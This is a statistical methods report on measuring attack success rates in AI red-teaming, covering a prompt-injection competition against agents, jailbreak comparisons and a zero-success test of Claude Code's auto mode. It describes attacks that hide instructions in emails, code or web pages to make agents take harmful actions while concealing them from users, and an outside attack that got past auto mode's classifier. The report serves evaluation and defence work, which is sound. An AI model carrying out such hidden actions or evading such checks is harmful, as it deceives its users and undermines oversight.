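# Reporting attack success rates when the model's output is random and its defences change

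## What an attack success rate estimates

Companies, government institutes and academic researchers test AI systems by attacking them. A tester sends a language model a request that it should refuse, or hides an instruction in a document that it will read, and then checks whether the model did the harmful thing. The tester divides the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts and publishes the result as a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists the conclusions people usually draw from comparing ASRs: that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a new safeguard helped, or that one attack method beats another.

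An attack success rate is hard to interpret because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one try and succeed on the next. The provider can also change the system under test at any time by retraining it or adding a filter, with or without an announcement.

In this report, the target is the whole system under attack, which consists of the model, its settings and its defences. A defence is anything that makes the target refuse or block an attack, such as safety training, a written instruction to the model, or a classifier (a separate model that screens inputs or outputs). A version is the target during a stated period with no known change to its model, settings or defences. The goal is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants to produce. An attempt is one run of one attack against the target. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether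 the attempt succeeded.

"ASR" has two common meanings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) define it in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* as the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once, while other testers use it to mean the share of attempts that succeeded. A published rate is ambiguous unless the tester says which meaning applies.

An attack success rate is an estimate of an estimand, the precisely defined quantity that the tester wants to know. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. "The new treatment is better" is a claim about future patients, and these figures would not support it if one of them turned out to be two-year survival. For attack tests, they define the estimand by a success criterion, a distribution of goals and the conditions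 under which the attacker works. Two rates support a comparison if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand.

### One competition, several rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, held by Gray Swan AI, a company that runs attack tests on AI models. The 464 participants attacked 13 models acting as agents, which could call software tools, edit code or click through web pages for a user. In each of 41 scenarios, the participant controlled one piece of material the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's reply to the user also had to show no sign of this.

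In a chat, participants ran an attack and read the agent's response, with no judge involved. They could then submit the attack for judging or keep working on it. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission.

The fourfold gap arises because participants chose which chats to submit. They submitted about one in four, presumably the ones they thought might have succeeded, so the per-submission rate depends on how well they could tell a success from a near miss. With the same attacks on the same target, someone who submits only chats that clearly succeeded gets a higher rate than someone who submits everything. Dziemian and colleagues rank the models by the per-chat rate, which avoids this problem but counts a successful chat as a failure if nobody submitted it.

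The gap between models also depends on whether one counts successes per chat or per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest per-chat rate, 0.5% over about 12,000 chats, but participants reached the goal at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). (The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of these results.) Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest per-chat rate, 8.5% over about 19,600 chats, and participants reached the goal at least once in all 37 scenarios. The two models' rates therefore differ by a factor of seventeen per chat but less than three per scenario.

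The success rate also depends on what counts as success. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had performed the harmful action, and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The organisers set the pass mark at 7, based on experience with earlier competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the reply also passed in roughly 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. The 16% is the relevant figure for readers who care about the harmful action whether or not it was hidden.

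One weakness of an open competition is that nobody assigns attackers to models. Gray Swan partly addressed this by hiding the model names. Each participant saw a different random set of aliases in alphabetical order, so nobody could knowingly target a model reputed to be weak, and the default model was effectively random. Most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's attack success rate and its number of attackers.

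The aliases don't equalise effort, though. Participants could switch models and scenarios freely and carry a working attack from one model to the next. The top 50 users, 11% of the participants, produced about 88% of the chats, of the submissions and of the successes. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical attacks, which succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

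The broad ranking still seems fairly reliable. Mostly the same people attacked all the models, uneven effort seems unlikely to explain a seventeen-fold gap, and the order of the models stayed largely stable through the competition. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% is less reliable. A few skilled people spending more time on one model could produce it, and Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on while Sonnet ran with it off.

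The absolute rates are even less reliable. Dziemian and colleagues call theirs an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers usually don't. That claim seems too strong, because the average includes novices' attempts and early drafts. A skilled attacker with a finished attack should succeed more often than 0.5% or 8.5% of the time.

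### Where the variation comes from

A repeat of the competition could produce a different attack success rate because of differences in the goals, the attacks, the model's random sampling, the judge or the date of testing. Collecting more data reduces the variation from only some of these sources.

Some attack goals are harder to achieve than others. The competition's per-chat rate was 4.82% in scenarios with software tools, 3.13% in those where the agent operated a screen, and 2.51% in coding. Three models that cannot process images were not tested in the screen scenarios, while much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high overall rate came from these scenarios, where its rate was 16.2%. A different mix of scenarios would have changed the overall rates even if the models had stayed the same.

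Whether the selection of test questions adds uncertainty depends on the quantity being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written as guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalised accuracy are wider because they also account for variation in which questions were selected.

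An attack success rate depends at least as much on the attacks as on the target. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. A success rate applies only to the set of attacks tested, so a test with weak attacks will make almost any target look secure.

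In the same reruns, attacks often failed on a model they had beaten before, because the model samples its output at random. During the competition, the organisers could run only one evaluation per attack and model, so the main data contain almost no information about this randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the standard decomposition of total variance as the sum of data variance, which comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question.

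Suppose two targets both have an average success probability of 5%. Against the uniform target, an attack on any goal succeeds 5% of the time. Against the all-or-nothing target, attacks always succeed on one goal in twenty and never on the rest. One attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen goals cannot distinguish the two, and the standard error of the rate (the typical size of its chance error) is 2.2 percentage points for both. With ten attempts per goal, the standard error falls to 0.7 points for the uniform target but stays at 2.2 for the all-or-nothing target, because nine of the ten attempts only repeat a known result. If the tester cares only about those 100 goals, a single attempt on each gives the all-or-nothing target's rate exactly.

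The attack success rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues applied one type of attack to 50 requests on each of three open models. Of the 150 cases, 144 (96.0%) succeeded under a rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase, but only 4 (2.7%) succeeded when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Nguyen and colleagues also reviewed 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely restated the request.

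Variation between reruns of the same judge and variation between judge models are different quantities. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measured the first and found that rerunning the model moved scores 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as rerunning the judges on a fixed response. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measured the second and found that differences between judge models made up more than 94% of the variance on a chat benchmark in its default set-up. Rerunning a judge does not show whether it is consistently too lenient.

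Time is the hardest source of variation to isolate, because attackers and targets both change. Successes in the competition increased roughly in proportion to attempts, but for several models they rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Someone may have found an effective strategy and reused it, but a weakened defence would have produced the same increase.

### The binomial model and its intervals

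For chance variation alone there is standard mathematics. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. The binomial model gives the probability of exactly x successes:

P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

It assumes that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the odds for the next, and that p stays constant through the test. The competition breaks both assumptions, since participants refined failed attacks and copied successful ones, and p varied with the person, the scenario and the model. Differences between goals are harmless if every attempt draws a fresh goal at random, because p is then the average success probability across goals. But if testers make many attempts on few goals, attempts on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together (clustering), and n overstates the information in the data.

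A confidence interval turns x and n into a range for p. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true p in 95% of repeated tests, provided the assumptions hold. The Wald interval takes the observed rate p̂ = x/n and goes 1.96 standard errors to each side:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wilson interval collects every p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and computes the standard error from that p instead of from p̂. This leads to a quadratic equation, whose solution, with z = 1.96, is

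[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the p at which getting x or more successes has a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which getting x or fewer has that probability.

| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (60%) | 17.1% to 102.9% | 23.1% to 88.2% | 14.7% to 94.7% |
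| 5 of 100 (5%) | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

With five attempts, the Wald interval extends above 100%, which is impossible, and the other two intervals are so wide that a 60% success rate shows little more than that the attack sometimes works. Even if all five attempts succeeded, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit would be only 47.8%. With 100 attempts, the Wald interval is still too low at both ends, although it looks plausible, and the upper end is what matters for a safety test.

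The Wald interval is unreliable near zero because its width depends on p̂. When a test happens to produce too few successes, p̂ is too low and the interval is too narrow. With no successes, the width is zero. The interval is also symmetric, even though p has very little room below p̂ and plenty above it. If the true p is 1% and a test makes 100 attempts, the chance of no successes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the Wald interval is then 0% to 0%. Over all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true value about 63% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval and 98% for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

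Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, report a milder failure, 92.5% coverage for the Wald interval at n = 100. But they averaged over success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and attacks on a well-defended target have a success probability near 0. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also recommended Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval for small samples, and warned that the textbook rules for when Wald is safe "cannot be trusted". Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage may be worth the extra width when the claim is that a system resists attack.

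Attack testers have started to follow this advice. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are near 0 or 1. Its significance tests also treat prompts as independent, and where they aren't, a different type of interval won't fix the error. For example, Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the competition's tool scenarios, about the width the binomial model gives for 90,000 independent attempts. Because 50 people did most of the work, the uncertainty about what a new crowd would achieve is almost certainly much larger.

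### What can change in a defence

A constant p also requires a constant target, and a provider can change each part of a defence separately. New weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can change its behaviour on every request, even if the product name stays the same. A developer can reword the system instruction, the text placed before each conversation, in minutes. A provider can also add a classifier, remove it or change its threshold without changing the model.

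Account blocking differs from the other changes because it acts on the attacker. Once the provider bans an account, every later attempt from it fails, so the attempts are no longer independent, and the testers have to decide whether to count a blocked attempt as a failure or exclude it. The provider can also make any of these changes without announcing it, and then the testers cannot say which version they attacked.

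An attack success rate also depends on the model's settings. In the reruns, 30% of the stored attacks worked on Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off. The Gray Swan organisers asked vendors to switch off the classifiers and filters that some of them run by default, so the rates they reported are for models without those defences and may not hold for products that include them.

Other fields faced these problems earlier. In clinical trials, researchers fix the estimand in advance and run a control group over the same period as the new treatment. Repeated-measures analysis, which deals with many readings from the same subject, can separate variation within a goal or attacker from variation between goals or attackers. Survey statisticians have methods for sampling from a defined population and for tracking change in it while the questionnaire is also changing.

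## The Claude Code test with no successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic that lets a Claude model read files, edit code and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before running most commands, but in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, detectors called probes scan for hidden instructions in what the model reads. A classifier also checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment.

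Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites several tests in support of the change. For one, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. The true success rate could still be above zero, and the upper limit on it depends heavily on whether one counts attempts or scenarios.

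### What Trajectory Labs tested

Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a fraudulent payment. The testers attacked Claude Code 2.1.205 and, for comparison, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex 0.144.5. Both were the public versions of 17 July 2026. They used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

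The figure of 720 is probably the number of attempts on each of three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), not the total for all three, though Anthropic's wording leaves this unclear. Ten runs of 72 scenarios make 720 attempts for a single model, and the two rates Anthropic gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% and 19.03%, match 42 and 137 successes out of 720. With their safeguards off, the Claude models had an average rate of 0.09%. Two successes in 2,160 attempts would give that rate, but a total of 720 attempts could not, since even one success would be 0.14%.

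| Target | Implied successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0 of 2,160 | 0% |
| Three Claude models, no added safeguards | 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

These counts are very weak evidence of how well auto mode works. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance. In other tests that Anthropic describes in the same post, auto mode let through 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into coding sessions, even after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against some of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86%.

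The comparison with Codex also has weaknesses. Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at a lower setting. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% applies to a version that was already out of date.

The testers also fixed the attacks in advance. They had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the models they reported on. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The card also shows how much a success rate depends on the attack set. On a benchmark of attacks from a Gray Swan competition, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, about a sixth of the Full Access rate against the same model in the Trajectory Labs test.

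### An upper bound from zero successes

The Wald interval for 0 of 720 runs from 0% to 0%, so a bound has to come from the binomial probabilities directly. Under the binomial model, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate p were above 0.42%, 720 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. This upper bound is one-sided because the lower limit can only be zero. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 0.51%.

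The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. For 720 attempts, the shortcut gives 0.417% and the exact formula gives 0.415%. The shortcut is less accurate for small samples. For ten attempts, it gives 30% and the exact formula gives 25.9%. A scenario in which the attack works a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of showing no success in ten attempts.

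If the unit is the scenario instead of the attempt, n is 72. None of the scenarios produced a success, so the exact bound is 4.1%, about ten times the bound from 720 attempts.

The two bounds apply to different quantities. The 0.42% bound is valid for a model's average success rate over exactly these 72 scenarios, provided that the runs are independent. The scenarios need not be equally hard. For a given average, a result of all zeros is less likely when success probabilities differ between scenarios than when they are equal, so differences in difficulty can only make the bound too high.

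The 4.1% applies to new scenarios of the same kind. It is an upper bound on the share of such scenarios in which at least one of ten runs would succeed. The success rate per attempt cannot be higher than that share, so 4.1% is also an upper bound on that rate, however similar the ten runs of a scenario are. The NIST guidance similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy.

Someone deciding whether to use auto mode cares about attacks that Trajectory Labs did not write, so 0.42% is the wrong bound for that decision. Even the 4.1% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, and nobody can draw such a sample. One can reasonably claim only that the 4.1% bound covers further scenarios that Trajectory Labs might have produced by the same method.

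### Repeated runs of one scenario

If repeated runs of a scenario add some information but less than new scenarios would, the bound for new scenarios should be somewhere between 0.42% and 4.1%. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs are. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts on the same scenario. If pᵢ is the success probability in scenario i and μ is the average over all scenarios, then

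ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [μ(1 − μ)]

The uniform target described earlier has ρ = 0, and the all-or-nothing target has ρ = 1.

To see how ρ affects the uncertainty, take J scenarios with m attempts each, and write σ² for the variance of a single outcome. The number of successes in one scenario has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m attempts contributes its own variance and each ordered pair of attempts contributes a covariance of ρσ². Adding up the scenarios and dividing by the squared number of attempts gives the variance of the success rate:

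Var(rate) = [σ² / (Jm)] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent attempts. The second, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which measures how much clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would provide the same information.

With ten runs per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 720 attempts are then equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 2.3%.

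More runs of the same scenarios would hardly lower this figure. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches J/ρ, which is 144 for 72 scenarios and ρ = 0.5. Ten runs per scenario already give 131, whereas adding 72 new scenarios with ten runs each would double that to 262. Pooling the three Claude models has the same limitation, because there are still only 72 scenarios and an attack that fails on one model may well fail on the others for the same reason. The 0.14% bound from treating all 2,160 attempts as independent is therefore probably too low.

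Counting random seeds as separate cases is the same mistake. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and testers often repeat a test with several seeds to see how much the result varies. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, finds a 5% success rate and reports n = 5,000. That n gives a 95% margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. But if ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, the effective sample size is 1,667 and the correct margin is 1.05 points.

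This mistake affects comparisons more than single rates. If the tester makes it for both of two equally vulnerable models, compared on separate sets of prompts, a significance test that should give a false positive 5% of the time will give one about 26% of the time.

More seeds do reduce the luck involved in generating an attack. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip maker Qualcomm, generated attacks with five seeds and found that the success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points between seeds in most set-ups, and by 50 points in one. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds. But they attribute part of the 50-point spread to their test set, which had only ten prompts, so that one changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. Running five seeds on each prompt gives 50 results but still tests only ten prompts.

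### Where a value for ρ could come from

The Trajectory Labs data contain no information about ρ for the Claude models in auto mode. An estimate of ρ compares the variation between scenarios with the total variation, and both are zero when every attempt fails.

Two very different targets could have produced no successes in 720 attempts. If every attack has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of this result is 0.999⁷²⁰, or 48.7%. If attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, the probability that a random set of 72 scenarios contains no vulnerable one is 0.99⁷², or 48.5%. The result is about equally likely for both targets, even though the second's success rate is ten times the first's.

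A tester can take the value of ρ from a similar test that had some successes. The system card for Opus 5 describes one in which professional attackers' prompt injections ran ten times in each of 129 browser scenarios. For each model, Anthropic reports the share of successful attempts and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Together, these numbers show how concentrated the successes were in particular scenarios.

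Attacks on Opus 5, with its reasoning mode on and no safeguards, succeeded 3.70% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about 40 of the 129 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 11 did. For Sonnet 5, also with reasoning on, the rate was 0.93%. Independent attempts would have succeeded in 11 or 12 scenarios, close to the 9 that Anthropic observed. Fitting a beta-binomial model (a standard model for clustered yes-or-no outcomes) gives ρ of about 0.6 for Opus 5 and about 0.07 for Sonnet 5. For the other models and settings without safeguards, ρ is between these values, and mostly 0.4 or higher.

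For the 720 attempts, ρ = 0.07 gives a bound of about 0.7% and ρ = 0.6 gives about 2.6%. The models with these two values of ρ faced the same scenarios. Higher values of ρ seem safer to use because they are more common in this test and because a bound that is too high does less damage than one that is too low.

These values of ρ all come from models without safeguards, but here they are applied to a model with safeguards. Anthropic also ran the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, and one in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 with reasoning and one in 1,290 without it, which are too few successes to estimate a correlation. Auto mode might stop attacks evenly across scenarios or leave a few scenarios unprotected, and ρ would be much higher in the second case.

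A borrowed ρ should also come from a test with a similar number of attempts per scenario. In a coding test in the same system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts, and at least once in 13 of the scenarios. Fitting the same statistical model to these figures gives a ρ of only about 0.026. With 200 attempts per scenario, that still produces a design effect of about six, so the 8,000 attempts give as much information as roughly 1,300 independent ones.

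### The cluster bootstrap and hierarchical models

The cluster bootstrap does not require a value for ρ. The tester draws 72 scenarios at random from the 72 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All ten results are included each time a scenario is drawn. The tester then computes the success rate of this new data set, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Because the results of each scenario stay together, the interval reflects the amount of clustering in the data.

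GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes under Auto-review give a rate of 5.83%, but the width of the bootstrap interval depends on how they were spread across scenarios. If they came from 42 different scenarios, the interval would be about 4.7% to 6.9%. If attacks succeeded every time in four scenarios and twice in a fifth, it would be about 1.4% to 11.4%.

Clustering also weakens the evidence that Claude Code really did better than Codex. The difference between 42 successes and none would be overwhelming if all attempts were independent, but the 42 successes could come from as few as five scenarios. If the two targets were equally vulnerable, each scenario in which they differed would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of all five favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. With six scenarios it would be 3.1%. Attacks rarely succeed on all ten runs, so the successes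 probably came from more than five scenarios, and the difference is probably real. The 137 successes in Full Access mode must have come from at least 14 scenarios, which puts that difference beyond reasonable doubt for this set of attacks.

The bootstrap fails when there are no successes, because every resample of 72 zeros is another 72 zeros and the interval is 0% to 0%. It is also unreliable when only two or three scenarios produced successes, because the result then depends mostly on how often those few are drawn. It also requires the scenarios to be independent. If Trajectory Labs wrote several of the 72 as variations on one idea, the tester should resample the ideas instead, and there would be fewer than 72 of them.

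A Bayesian hierarchical model can produce a bound from all-zero data, because it adds assumptions to make up for what the data lack. The beta-binomial version has three layers:

1. Each scenario has its own success probability pᵢ, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean μ and correlation ρ.
2. The number of successes in a scenario's ten runs follows a binomial distribution with probability pᵢ.
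3. The tester chooses prior distributions for μ and ρ that express what is plausible before the test.

Bayes' rule combines these layers with the results to give a posterior distribution for μ. The upper bound is the value that μ falls below with 95% probability. With S = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that a scenario shows no success in m runs is the product of the terms 1 − μS/(S + j) for j from 0 to m − 1. For ρ = 0.5 and ten runs, this is (1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/10). Raising it to the power of 72 gives the probability of no successes in all 720 attempts. With a flat prior for μ, which treats all success rates as equally plausible beforehand, the bound is 1.4%.

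That is well below the 2.3% from the design effect, although ρ is 0.5 in both calculations. Part of the gap arises because the design effect describes the variance of a rate and gives only an approximate bound when there are no successes. Most of it comes from the shape of the beta distribution, in which vulnerable scenarios range from slightly to completely vulnerable. Ten runs would expose many of the milder ones. If each scenario is instead either immune or one where attacks succeed about half the time, ρ is again 0.5 but the bound is 2.1%. With no successes, the data give no reason to prefer one shape over the other.

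The bound also depends on the prior. A common alternative to the flat prior weights rates in proportion to 1/√μ, which favours low rates and lowers the bound from 1.4% to 0.9%. Treating ρ as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, raises the bound to about 2.5%.

| Assumptions about the 720 failed attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 0.42% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.07, flat prior for μ | 0.54% |
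| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.5, prior favouring low rates | 0.9% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.5, flat prior for μ | 1.4% |
| Scenarios immune or about half open, ρ = 0.5 | 2.1% |
| Design effect, ρ = 0.5 | 2.3% |
| Beta-binomial, flat priors for μ and ρ | 2.5% |
| Scenarios as the units | 4.1% |

A tester who publishes only one of these figures should probably choose 4.1%, because it requires no assumptions about the prior, the shape of the distribution or ρ. The hierarchical model is more useful when a test has some successes, since the data can then correct a poor prior.

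### An outside attack on auto mode

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that he would like to see more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. On 26 August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode. He ran three variants five times each, and they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports the counts as 3, 3 and 4 successes out of 5.

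The samples are small. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 14.7% to 94.7% for 3 of 5 and 28.4% to 99.5% for 4 of 5. Pooling the three variants gives 10 of 15, with an interval of 38% to 88%, which is valid only if all three have the same success probability. Still, the lowest limit, 14.7%, is more than three times the most cautious bound from the Trajectory Labs test, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

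The results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured an average over a fixed set of scenarios, while Rehberger measured one attack that he had developed and selected because it worked. Suppose that one attack in a hundred works two times in three and the other ninety-nine never work. The average success rate is then 0.67%. A random set of 72 attacks contains no working ones almost half the time, so a test like Trajectory Labs' would often record no successes. A researcher who searches until he finds a working attack and then runs it 15 times should expect about ten successes.

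Rehberger's attack may also be outside the range of attacks that Trajectory Labs sampled from. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader that the attack is not a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. If that is right, even a perfect test of prompt injection would not have measured this risk. Trajectory Labs and Rehberger may have tested different versions of Claude Code, too. Trajectory Labs used the release of 17 July, and Anthropic updated Claude Code often. As Crosley notes, a release on 1 September, less than a week after Rehberger published, narrowed what auto mode approves by itself, though Anthropic did not claim that this would stop the attack.

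Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The Next Web reports that Anthropic, in Rehberger's paraphrase, described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. That description is sensible, but it fits badly with using a 0% attack success rate to promote the feature. A user who worries about a determined attacker needs to know how well the best attack works and how hard it is to find. The Trajectory Labs average shows neither. Rehberger's 15 runs give a rough estimate of how well one good attack works, but they don't show how many ideas failed before it.

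## One attempt against many in jailbreak comparisons

Rehberger could discard the ideas that failed and publish the one that worked. Many attackers can do the same because they can easily try again. Testers often allow for this by counting a goal as reached if at least one of k attempts succeeds. The share of goals reached is the success rate within k attempts, or ASR@k. It rises with k even if the attack gets no better, so you can't tell which of two attacks is stronger by comparing rates with different values of k.

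### A comparison of 392 responses with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They concluded that their method was more effective.

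For each request, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps on each request, but the judge then saw a single response. Huang and colleagues' 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, while GCG's 31% is an ASR@1. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time.

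The two rates estimate different quantities, like two-year and three-year survival in the drug trial described earlier. Even if the two drugs were identical, the two-year figure would be higher, and enrolling more patients would not remove the difference. For a fairer test of the jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 versions of the request succeeds, taken from the 500 it produced along the way. The original figures don't show which method would do better.

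To measure how much repeated sampling contributes by itself, they also sent 100 requests to the same model and collected 49 responses to each under every setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is). Success within 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. At low temperature, the model answers a request similarly each time, so most requests either nearly always work or never do. At higher temperatures, some requests that nearly always worked do so less often, and some that never worked occasionally succeed. The average success rate hardly changes, but more requests have some chance of success, and 49 attempts are enough to find many of them.

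In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0. Within 50 samples, 83% of the requests produced at least one response that the judge counted as a success. The earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their success rates are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a new jailbreak's ASR@k should show that it beats k repeats of the plain request.

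The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so these rates can't be used to judge current systems. The 83% may be too high even for Llama 2, because many of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it mistakes 1% of failed responses for successes, 50 failed responses will produce at least one false success 39.5% of the time.

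### From one attempt to k attempts

Suppose each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5%, this is 40.1% for ten attempts and 99.4% for 100.

Putting a target's average success rate into this formula gives the right ASR@k only if p is the same for every goal. Otherwise, the tester has to apply the formula to each goal separately and then average the results. The uniform and all-or-nothing targets described earlier both have a one-attempt rate of 5%, but after 100 attempts per goal, the attacker has reached 99.4% of goals on the uniform target and still 5% on the all-or-nothing one.

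Most real targets fall between these extremes. For a given average success rate, differences in the rate between goals always lower ASR@k, because repeated successes on the same goal don't raise it. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on ASR@k when attempts are independent.

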